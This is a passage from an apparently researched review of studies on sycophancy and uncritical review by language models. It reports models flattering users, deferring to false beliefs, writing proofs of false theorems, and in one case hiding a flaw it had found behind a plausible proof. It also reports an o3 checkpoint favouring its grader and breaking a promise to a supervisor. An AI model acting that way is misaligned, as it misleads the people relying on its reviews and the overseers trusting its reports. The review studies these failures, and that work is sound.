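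A larger effect appeared without any training. Fourteen assistants received 3,298 messages, each written to invite agreement, and in some runs a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of conversation about science, mathematics and code separated the user's profile from the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

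These users were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. But they suggest that an assistant that remembers a researcher's views may review her plan less critically than the same assistant would in a fresh session.

The models also differed widely. The profile added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and without a profile the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Presumably all 14 models had some form of preference training. If so, how a developer does that training and builds the rest of the model matters much more than whether the developer uses preference training at all.

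### Three models followed from stage to stage

None of this shows when in training a model becomes agreeable. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) object that papers have widely repeated the preference-training explanation without testing the earlier stages. They tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage, and ran three benchmarks on each checkpoint.

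SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The model answers 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. When it gets one right, another model argues for a wrong answer, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, then by giving a justification, and finally by inventing a citation. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

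The benchmark named after Ethan Perez, lead author of the paper that introduced it, measures a model's agreement with a user's opinions. The user describes their background and beliefs about politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Its prompts include 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 posts, the community decided that they had. A judge model checks whether each answer comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. The score in the table averages four of these measures.

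| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
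| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. On ELEPHANT, by contrast, SFT added 27 to 35 points to each model's score.

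A model with no bias would score 50% on the Perez benchmark, so the 92% figure somewhat understates preference training's share. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's bias after SFT was about 83% of its later level. The base models' scores are also hard to interpret, because a base model that reads a biography followed by a question probably continues in the voice of the person described rather than deferring to them.

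The ELEPHANT average also hides large changes in opposite directions. On the Reddit posts, preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9% and the share that comforted the poster from 74.0% to 87.6%, but it lowered the share that accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. Preference training seems to have made this model more likely to question a poster's account but less likely to say plainly what the poster should do. A reviewer with both tendencies might point out a flaw in a plan and still leave its author thinking she could go ahead.

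SycEval allows a rough check on whether a model can tell good challenges from bad ones, because it also includes challenges that push a model from a wrong answer to the right one. A good reasoner should give way to those and resist challenges to its right answers. On the mathematics questions, preference training made Tülu 3 abandon fewer right answers (23.0%, down from 27.6%) and many more wrong ones (73.5%, up from 43.3%). A change in its general willingness to back down would have moved both rates in the same direction, so it had become better at telling good challenges from bad ones. After the same kind of training, Olmo 3 abandoned more of its right answers (53.5%, up from 46.9%), with no clear change on its wrong ones (40.4%, from 38.1%).

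The earlier finding was that unwarranted agreement in Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO, but by the three averages in the table, the same stage of the same model added only 2 to 4 points. Researchers who test only one form of sycophancy could therefore conclude that preference training is the main cause or that it contributes almost nothing, depending on which form they choose.

### Who wrote the SFT examples

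If models are already agreeable after SFT, an obvious possible cause is the examples they imitated. Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic choices from independent ones, then measured how strongly each training example produced it. On average, SFT data and preference data scored about the same. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT.

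This part of the study is less convincing than the benchmarks. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the top-scoring datasets were math problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson taking his children to the pool. Nobody in these problems asks for approval, so the pattern probably reflects named people and pleasant wording as well as deference. When the researchers strengthened the pattern inside Olmo 3, at the layer they had used to score the data, the model's answers barely became more sycophantic.

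Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so a preference dataset can have an unremarkable average and still push the model strongly in one direction. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored slightly higher on the sycophancy pattern than the rejected ones. This agrees with the Meta audit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite the ELEPHANT team's finding of a small difference in the same direction across four preference datasets.

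A more serious problem is where the SFT examples came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of them, and that those models had already gone through preference training. Several SmolLM3 datasets have Qwen3-32B, a fully trained assistant from Alibaba, in their names. Raters could therefore have made a large assistant agreeable, and that assistant could then have written agreeable examples for a small model to copy. The small model would look sycophantic after SFT and change little during its own preference training, which roughly matches the benchmark results.

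In the study's one preliminary check on this, a Stanford dataset of human preferences scored below both the SFT and the preference data. But that low average shows little about what an assistant learns when training rewards it for the answers people prefer. A better test would run SFT twice on the same prompts, once with answers written by people and once with answers from a preference-trained assistant, and compare the results. Until someone does that, the study shows that a model need not pick up the habit in its own preference stage, but it can't rule out that human preferences played a part.

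### Agreement learned from a warm manner

Training a model to imitate examples can make it more agreeable, even when the examples teach only a manner of speaking. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses and found that the models made more errors and more often validated users' false beliefs.

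The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 1,617 real conversations in which the assistant's replies had been rewritten to be warmer and more empathetic while keeping their content. The training used only SFT, with no raters or reward model. On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, the difference grew to 11 points, so roughly 4 of those points reflect extra deference to the user, and the rest are errors the warm models made even without the false belief.

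Two of the models were also fine-tuned in the same way on cold, direct replies to the same conversations. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Warmth training left scores on general knowledge and mathematics almost unchanged in most of the models, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the higher error rates.

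The five models were already finished assistants when the experiment began, and most had presumably learned something from raters. The result therefore shows that SFT can increase agreeableness, but not that it would create it from nothing. The rewritten replies kept their content, yet the change in tone still affected the models' answers. This is a concern for critique because a developer who wants only to make reviews gentler may also change their substance.

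### Reinforcement learning and the grader

The largest late increase in Yang's data came after preference training ended. Olmo 3's score on the Perez benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during its last stage, verifiable-reward training, with the sharpest rise on political questions. The share of right answers it abandoned on SycEval's mathematics questions rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, while its ELEPHANT score fell by about a point. Tülu 3 changed little during the same type of final stage, though at 92.0% on the Perez benchmark it had little room to rise.

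This is hard to reconcile with explanations based on human approval, since an automatic check has no opinions to flatter. The published data for the stage contains prompts and rewards but no answers, so Yang and colleagues could not search it for the source of the effect.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to work out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this on four copies of OpenAI's o3. The copies were saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

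Researchers fine-tuned each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents about who prefers what. In one version, OpenAI's automatic code grader favours double quotation marks and users favour single ones, and in another these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how a model behaves. If the model's code matches the grader's stated preference in both versions, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the user's.

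Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints from the training run sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The model's choices changed comparatively little when users, leadership and the law conflicted with one another, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

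Højmark and colleagues then tested whether the model would break a promise, a weightier matter than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped those preferences, it did so 9% of the time. A copy from early in training broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. This test compared the grader's preferences with those of OpenAI's leadership, so the evidence that the model puts the grader above users comes only from coding style.

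Such a model will disregard the user when it predicts that the grader will reward something else, which distinguishes it from a flatterer. As a reviewer, it might criticize a plan harshly when the request looks like a test of fault-finding, but approve the same plan when it predicts a reward for being agreeable. Its results on critique benchmarks would then be a poor guide to how it reviews a colleague's draft.

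The same habit of guessing the expected answer might explain the result of Olmo 3's last training stage. Each Perez question offers two options and a biography that points to one of them, and a model used to guessing the expected answer could learn to pick that option. This is speculation, since nobody has run the o3 experiment on Olmo 3 and the two models were trained very differently.

### How much of "preference training causes it" survives

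Sycophancy originates before preference training. Sharma's team observed it before reinforcement learning began, and Yang's team found that most of it was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ibrahim's team increased it by training only on rewritten examples. A developer who skips the preference stage but keeps the usual SFT data should therefore still expect an agreeable assistant.

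The evidence supports fairly well the more modest claim that the effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on what the raters reward. Raters in two of the three datasets prefer agreement, by a margin large enough for training to enlarge, and in Chatbot Arena they prefer it even when the claim is wrong. Training on such data can make a model more sycophantic, as it did for Olmo 3 on all three benchmarks. Badly chosen feedback can also cause this suddenly, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But Tülu 3 became better at judging challenges to its mathematics after the same kind of training, and the Community Alignment raters gave the sort of feedback that would help a critic.

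Human preferences may still shape much of what supervised fine-tuning teaches, because preference-trained assistants wrote some of the examples. If so, it would be roughly true that preference training causes agreeableness across the industry's models as a whole, but false for many individual training runs.

The evidence against preference training is also weakest where the theory predicts the most harm. SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are small, and each went through its preference data only once, using DPO or a close relative. The formula predicts the greatest amplification when a developer optimises hard against a reward model. Sharma's team had access to a run of that type, and the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's wishes during training, but that model is now very old. Frontier developers don't publish copies of their models from each training stage, so outsiders can't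 repeat Yang's comparison on the assistants that people would ask to review a safety plan.

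## Tests with known flaws in papers and proofs

Outsiders cannot observe a frontier model's training, but they can test the finished assistant. They give it a paper or proof with a known error, ask for a review, and check whether the review identifies the error. Repeating this over many papers gives a detection rate. Suitable errors are hard to find. Withdrawn papers contain real ones, but the withdrawal notes often don't specify what went wrong. Many researchers therefore insert errors into sound work themselves, or have a model do it.

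The test also needs sound work to measure false alarms, and it can mislead without it. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to judge mathematical statements drawn from research papers. Training raised its score from 40% to 87% on a benchmark that contained only false statements. On a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the trained model rejected 79% of the false ones but also 52% of the true ones. Before training it had rejected about 38% of each, so it did get better at telling them apart, but its d′ is still only about 0.77. If one statement in ten were false, only about one in seven of its rejections would be correct.

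### Errors that models miss when told to look

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model screened out errors that seemed too easy to find. It then searched for each remaining error, having been told that the paper contained one, and the researchers discarded every error it found. These steps and some technical losses left 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025. Taking one error per paper from each set gave 713 test cases. In a sample of 59 papers, human annotators judged 97% of GPT-5's errors and 90% of Gemini's valid.

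Five models then received the altered papers as PDFs, with instructions to find errors and quote up to ten passages containing them, starting with the most serious. An error counted as found if a quoted passage matched one the error affected.

| Model | Found in first passage quoted | Found in first three | Found in up to ten | Median number of passages quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
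| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead in the ten-passage column comes from its longer lists. When each model can quote only three passages, GPT-5 is 3.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 19. The benchmark has no error-free papers, so it doesn't test whether GPT-5 would also have quoted nine passages from a sound one. A model also gets credit for quoting the right passage whether or not it can explain the mistake, so the score measures how well it locates errors more than how well it understands them.

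These rates are a poor guide to how often models catch ordinary mistakes, because the researchers deliberately removed the easy ones. But they show that missing an error once is weak evidence that a model can't find it. A copy of GPT-5 had looked for every GPT-5 error in the final set and missed it, yet GPT-5 found 31% of those errors in the main test. Slightly more generous scoring in the main test explains some of the difference, and chance probably explains some too.

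Agreeableness is a poor explanation for the misses in this benchmark, because the models were asked to find errors and no user had expressed any hope for the paper. In most cases, the models seem not to have noticed the flaw.

### A general review and a search for errors

If a model finds more errors when told to look for them than when asked for a review, then it could have found some of the errors it misses in ordinary reviews. The usual source for this contrast is *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023). Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors, with occasional false alarms. The six papers where it failed did not include a full proof, so it would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error.

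Liu and Shah tried three prompts on the 13 papers, each asking GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct. Xi and colleagues later described this study somewhat inaccurately, saying that GPT-4 struggled with the papers when asked for a general review and did better when asked for errors. That contrast comes from Liu and Shah's earlier pilot, in which targeted questions produced much more useful answers than a request to "write a review". The pilot was a reasonable basis for choosing a prompt, but it is weak evidence about what models hold back.

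In August 2026, Alharbi (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserting 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most were contradictions, such as a 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract but a 2.25-fold speed-up in the results. Each error could be detected from the manuscript alone. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts with an ordinary prompt and again with an added instruction to verify. An error counted as detected only if the review gave both its location and its nature.

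The models named 12.1% of the errors in ordinary reviews and 22.2% in reviews with the verification instruction, so they could find nearly twice as many errors as they ordinarily reported. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* found a similar gap for flawed premises.

Two features of the experiment make this gap weaker evidence that the models were reluctant to criticise. First, the verification instruction told them to compare the abstract's numbers with the tables and the descriptions of figures with the images, where many of the errors were. It may have helped more by showing them where to look than by giving them permission to be critical. Second, the models received the instruction only for manuscripts with inserted errors, so the audit has no false-alarm rate for it. Their detection rate would also have risen if the instruction had simply made them more willing to complain.

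The details of the reviews fit complacency better than flattery. Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, which a reader can spot in a single sentence. In their ordinary reviews, neither model reported any of the reversed trends, which a reader can catch only by checking a sentence against a table elsewhere in the paper. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the models had never received, although the review form called for "not assessable" in that case. A reviewer that invents such a description is filling in a form, and would probably do so whoever had written the paper. Changing the authors' affiliations to prestigious or obscure institutions affected neither the scores nor the detection rate.

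Asking the two models for errors recovered only a tenth of the total, and they still missed 78%. They missed most of the errors because they failed to see them or didn't search properly. Both models are fairly old, and a stronger one might miss far fewer.

### High scores for weak papers

Many venues ask reviewers for a score as well as comments, and a model can list a paper's faults and still give it a score that amounts to approval. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers in Alharbi's sample an average of 3.4 out of 10, the borderline ones 5.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The two models, when given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. When they also received the figures, they gave higher scores and found fewer errors.

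*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models systematically overrate weaker submissions, based on ratings by 12 models of 898 accepted and rejected papers from three conferences. The finding is hard to interpret because the overrating could come from a generous standard, from an inability to tell weak papers from strong ones, or from both. For example, a reviewer who couldn't tell them apart and gave every paper a 7 would overrate the weak papers by more than three points and the strong ones by almost nothing.

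Their comparison between models is more informative. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point below the human average at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them lower than people did at all three venues. So training a model to be an assistant doesn't inevitably inflate its scores. But GPT-5.4's low average doesn't prove good judgement, since the model could have marked down the wrong papers.

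For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 ICLR submissions in the form the human reviewers saw, which matters because authors often repair flaws in later versions. They then compared how models and people scored the papers that the conference later accepted or rejected.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference |
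|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

Llama's and Qwen's scores are useless for this purpose. GPT-5's are generous but informative. It separates the two groups by about 0.9 standard deviations of its own scores, while people separate them by about 1.5. People have an advantage in this comparison because their scores are averages over about four reviewers and helped decide which papers were accepted. A conference could correct for some of GPT-5's generosity by setting a higher bar for its scores, or developers could fine-tune a stricter reviewer, but neither would help with a model that gives good and bad papers similar scores.

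GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, but it gave an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. It raised 46% of the concerns from human reviews that a grading model had classed as essential. When the researchers limited each review to a typical human number of concerns, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as a single human reviewer's.

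Some of these reviews may therefore name a serious flaw and approve the paper anyway. But GPT-5 also left out more than half of the essential concerns, and a reviewer who misses the fatal problem will give a higher score. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare GPT-5's scores for flawed papers when it named the main flaw and when it didn't. *BadScientist* (2025) found a more direct example, in which AI reviewers flagged integrity concerns about papers and still recommended accepting them.

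The long lists are also a problem because a researcher who receives 36 concerns about her plan, along with a favourable verdict, has to work out for herself which one is fatal. If she hopes to go ahead, she may well fix the easy ones and stop.

### Proofs of false statements

Mathematics allows cleaner tests because whether a theorem is false does not depend on the reviewer's standards. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 504 plausible but false statements, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined. The researchers then asked ten models to prove each statement and counted how often a model produced a "proof" instead of noticing that the statement was false.

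GPT-5 accepted 29.0% of the false statements, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 70.2%, the highest. Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer false statements, but there were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the third-highest score on the original problems.

To see how far ability explains the failures, Petrov and colleagues split the proof problems by whether each model could solve the true version. GPT-5 "proved" the false version in 47.7% of the cases where it could not solve the original and 21.5% of those where it could. Difficulty clearly matters, since a model that doesn't understand a problem is unlikely to notice that its statement has been made false. But a lack of mathematical skill does not easily explain the 21.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, the two rates were almost the same, at 43.2% and 42.4%.

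The models also produced more false proofs, by up to 15.6 points, when the researchers made it appear that the model itself had proposed the theorem earlier in the conversation. If the models were only deferring to the user, they would probably have produced fewer. They seem to accept whatever statement is already in the conversation, which is closer to complacency than to deference.

Telling the models to check the statement before proving it reduced the problem. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of false proofs fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. But most of the gains came from answers in which the model proved the true theorem instead, without telling the user that the original statement was wrong. The benchmark counts these answers as successes, but a reviewer who did the same would have failed, because the author would be left with a false statement and a proof of a different one.

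Newer figures come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a regularly updated set of mathematics tests called MathArena. In one of them, BrokenArXiv, models are asked to prove false statements made by altering results from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model succeeds if it responds that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. Another test, ArXivMath, roughly measures ability using research-level questions with definite answers. The figures are from May 2026.

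| Model | False statements it did not claim to prove | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 56.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

Mathematical ability does not explain these differences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on the research questions, but GPT-5.4 resists more than twice as many false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 answers more research questions than Step 3.5 Flash but resists half as many false statements. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on false statements nearly doubled while the score on research questions rose by only 7 points, so something other than mathematical ability probably changed as well.

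It is less clear that the change made the model better at telling true statements from false ones. BrokenArXiv contains only false statements, and a model gets credit for merely saying it can't find a proof. A model that had become quicker to give up or object would score higher, just as Cheng's did. To check this, someone would need to ask GPT-5.5 to prove true statements of the same difficulty and count how often it refused.

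The same paper contains a hint that the form of the request matters a great deal. It compares three models' marks for solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the final marks after human review. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions earned a final mark of 47.0%. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, while Claude gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. GPT-5.4 therefore grades flawed proofs accurately, at least on the contest's six problems, yet it claims to prove 62% of false statements when asked to. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests use different mathematics.

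Cheng and colleagues found a similar split within one benchmark. Their trained model's 87% score came from a "disprove" version of BrokenArXiv. On the version that measures sycophancy, which uses the same 61 statements, training raised the model's score only from 15% to 19%, a change small enough to be chance. The model had become very ready to call a statement false, but it still went along with most of the false statements when it was not prompted to object.

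### Flaws that the model saw and left out

When a model writes a proof of a false theorem, readers cannot tell from the proof whether the model believed the theorem, but they sometimes can from its private reasoning. In *System card*, a post on a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, Taucher (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Given a difficult theorem to prove, the model concluded in its scratchpad that the theorem could not be true, but it left this out of its final answer and gave a plausible-looking proof.

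That is a clear case of a flaw a model found and did not report. But it is one transcript, and the detection rates above don't separate such cases from flaws the model never noticed. Telling them apart would require reading the reasoning behind each miss, or asking the model afterwards how confident it was in the work. Asking has not worked well so far. When Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their confidence in 16 answers to each problem, choosing the answer with the highest or lowest confidence did little to avoid the false proofs.

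These tests also differ from the researcher's request about her monitor test in whose work is being judged. A conference reviewer is asking about a paper by strangers who take no part in the conversation. A model trained to be helpful to its user has no reason to go easy on them, and might even please the user by finding fault. The researcher is asking about her own plan, and her message may show how much she hopes it will work, a cue that other experiments vary deliberately. If models mainly soften criticism for the person they are talking to, tests on strangers' papers will underestimate how much criticism they leave out when users ask about their own work.

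Her flaw also differs from most of the errors in these benchmarks, which make some statement in the text false. A patient reader can find those errors by checking each statement against the rest of the paper or against known mathematics. Every sentence in her plan could be true, but she never tells the agent to hide its sabotage. A reviewer would find that omission only by asking what a hostile agent would do that the test doesn't include.

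## Experiments that change how the request is worded

Researchers can study how a model treats a plan that its own user hopes to carry out by giving it the same work several times and changing only the wording of the request. This is more direct than testing it on strangers' papers and theorems, which shows little about how it treats a user's own plan. Because the model and the work stay the same, a lack of ability cannot fully explain a change in the verdict. But new wording can make the model more or less willing to object, and it can also point the model towards a flaw or away from it. Counting false alarms on sound work helps to separate these two effects.

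### Reassuring words about code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether C and C++ functions were safe or vulnerable, using 435 vulnerable functions and a repaired version of each. They kept the code the same and varied a sentence of the request that described the author, the stakes, the task or the result of an earlier check.

When the request mentioned the benefits of clearing safe code quickly, the share of vulnerable functions that the models flagged was, on average, 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral request. Mentioning the damage that a missed vulnerability could cause made almost no difference.

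The formulas for discrimination and threshold show what the result of an earlier check did. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, it flagged 28.28% of the vulnerable functions and 22.99% of the repaired ones. On the bell curve these shares are at −0.575 and −0.739, which gives

d′ = −0.575 − (−0.739) ≈ 0.16

c = −½ (−0.575 − 0.739) ≈ 0.66

The table gives the same calculation for the other conditions and for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

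| Model | Result of the earlier check | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28% | 23% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Not mentioned | 52% | 49% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 | Vulnerable | 69% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not mentioned | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
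| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The threshold fell by about one standard deviation in both models between the "safe" and "vulnerable" cues. Sonnet's discrimination did not change, and Llama's changed so little that the difference could be chance. Across all models and cues, false alarms rose by 0.99 percentage points for each additional percentage point of vulnerable functions flagged.

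That near-perfect match is less impressive than it looks, because a model that can't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired copy will flag both at the same rate whatever the wording, and Llama could barely tell them apart. The experiment clearly shows that reassurance changes the threshold for flagging a function. It can't show whether reassurance would also make a good critic worse at telling the two versions apart, because none of these models was a good critic of this code.

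The model sometimes reached a correct verdict without finding the flaw. In one comparison, changing the description of the author led GPT-5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions it had previously called safe. It identified the real vulnerability in two of them and part of it in two more. In the other five, it objected to something that wasn't wrong.

On average, descriptions of the author affected the proprietary models much less than the open ones. For Sonnet 4.6, changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Attributing the code to a senior security engineer instead of a junior developer made the model miss 12 vulnerabilities and catch 15 others. The descriptions also had more effect on flaws that take reasoning to find. They moved detection by 17 points for flaws that require following the program's state, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The omission in the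 monitor test is much more like the flaws that require following state.

### Claims that end the search

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false reassurances and false warnings were not equally persuasive, which suggests that wording does more than move the threshold. They took pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from the same source and attached notes like those a code-analysis tool produces. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each with true notes about the same lines of code.

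With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 64% when the notes contained false assurances. Of seven models tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes they helped. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions when the notes contained false warnings, compared with 67% with true notes.

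The models' answers suggest why. When the note was a false warning, deepseek-chat went to the line, found the check and disputed the note in 80% of its answers. It disputed false assurances in only 28%. But when Liu and Gao gave it the claims in a separate request and asked it to check them, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. It could detect most of the false assurances but had not checked them the first time. Because the notes came from a tool and there was no user to flatter, this is a fairly pure case of complacency.

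Research plans contain many assurances. If a researcher writes that the sabotage covers the realistic cases, a reviewer who accepts this won't ask whether the agent hides what it does.

Liu and Gao also tried to fix the problem by rewording the request. Their best wording presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on 83 functions. On new functions, detection rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had chosen this wording as the best of four on those same 83 functions, which exaggerated its benefit. Much popular advice about prompts probably has the same weakness, because people try several phrasings on a few examples and recommend the one that did best.

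A separate checking step worked better. One request checked each note against the code, and the reviewing model then received the results, with refuted notes marked. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. The comparison included repaired functions, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the model objecting more often in general. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant. The checker also made mistakes. In the earlier test of individual claims, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns, so a reviewer that relied on the checker alone would dismiss many real warnings.

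### A stated belief and a plausible argument

People who ask for a review often reveal what they hope to hear. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether a stated belief changes a research conclusion. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, analyse the same survey data 20 times each to see whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs and Codex in 3.

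In another condition, the request opened by describing the agent as a social scientist who strongly believed the hypothesis. The agents chose somewhat different methods, but their average estimates hardly changed, and the number of supportive conclusions rose only to 5 and 4. Differences that small could be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect. The request attributed the belief to the agent rather than the user, so the experiment doesn't quite test deference to a user.

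The effect was much larger when the researchers explicitly asked the agents to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then reported support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates stayed about the same. Codex reported support in 5. Claude Code was following an instruction, so this is not evidence of what it would do unprompted. But it shows how far a conclusion can depart from the evidence in the same report. A review that names a flaw and then approves the plan has the same problem.

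Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. It stated in advance what result would count as support in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral request and in 8 of 20 with the biased instruction. But missing rules can't fully explain the change. With the biased instruction, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. Asking a reviewer to commit to its criteria before it reads a plan is sensible, but this experiment gives little reason to think it would be enough.

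An argument can be more persuasive than a bare opinion. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without explicit reasoning, on 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers. Average accuracy was 59%. They then added a wrong answer to each problem and presented it as the user's own view.

| What the user's message added | Relative loss of accuracy |
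|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| A wrong answer with reasons the researchers had made up | 7% |
| A wrong answer with reasoning that another model had produced | 34% |

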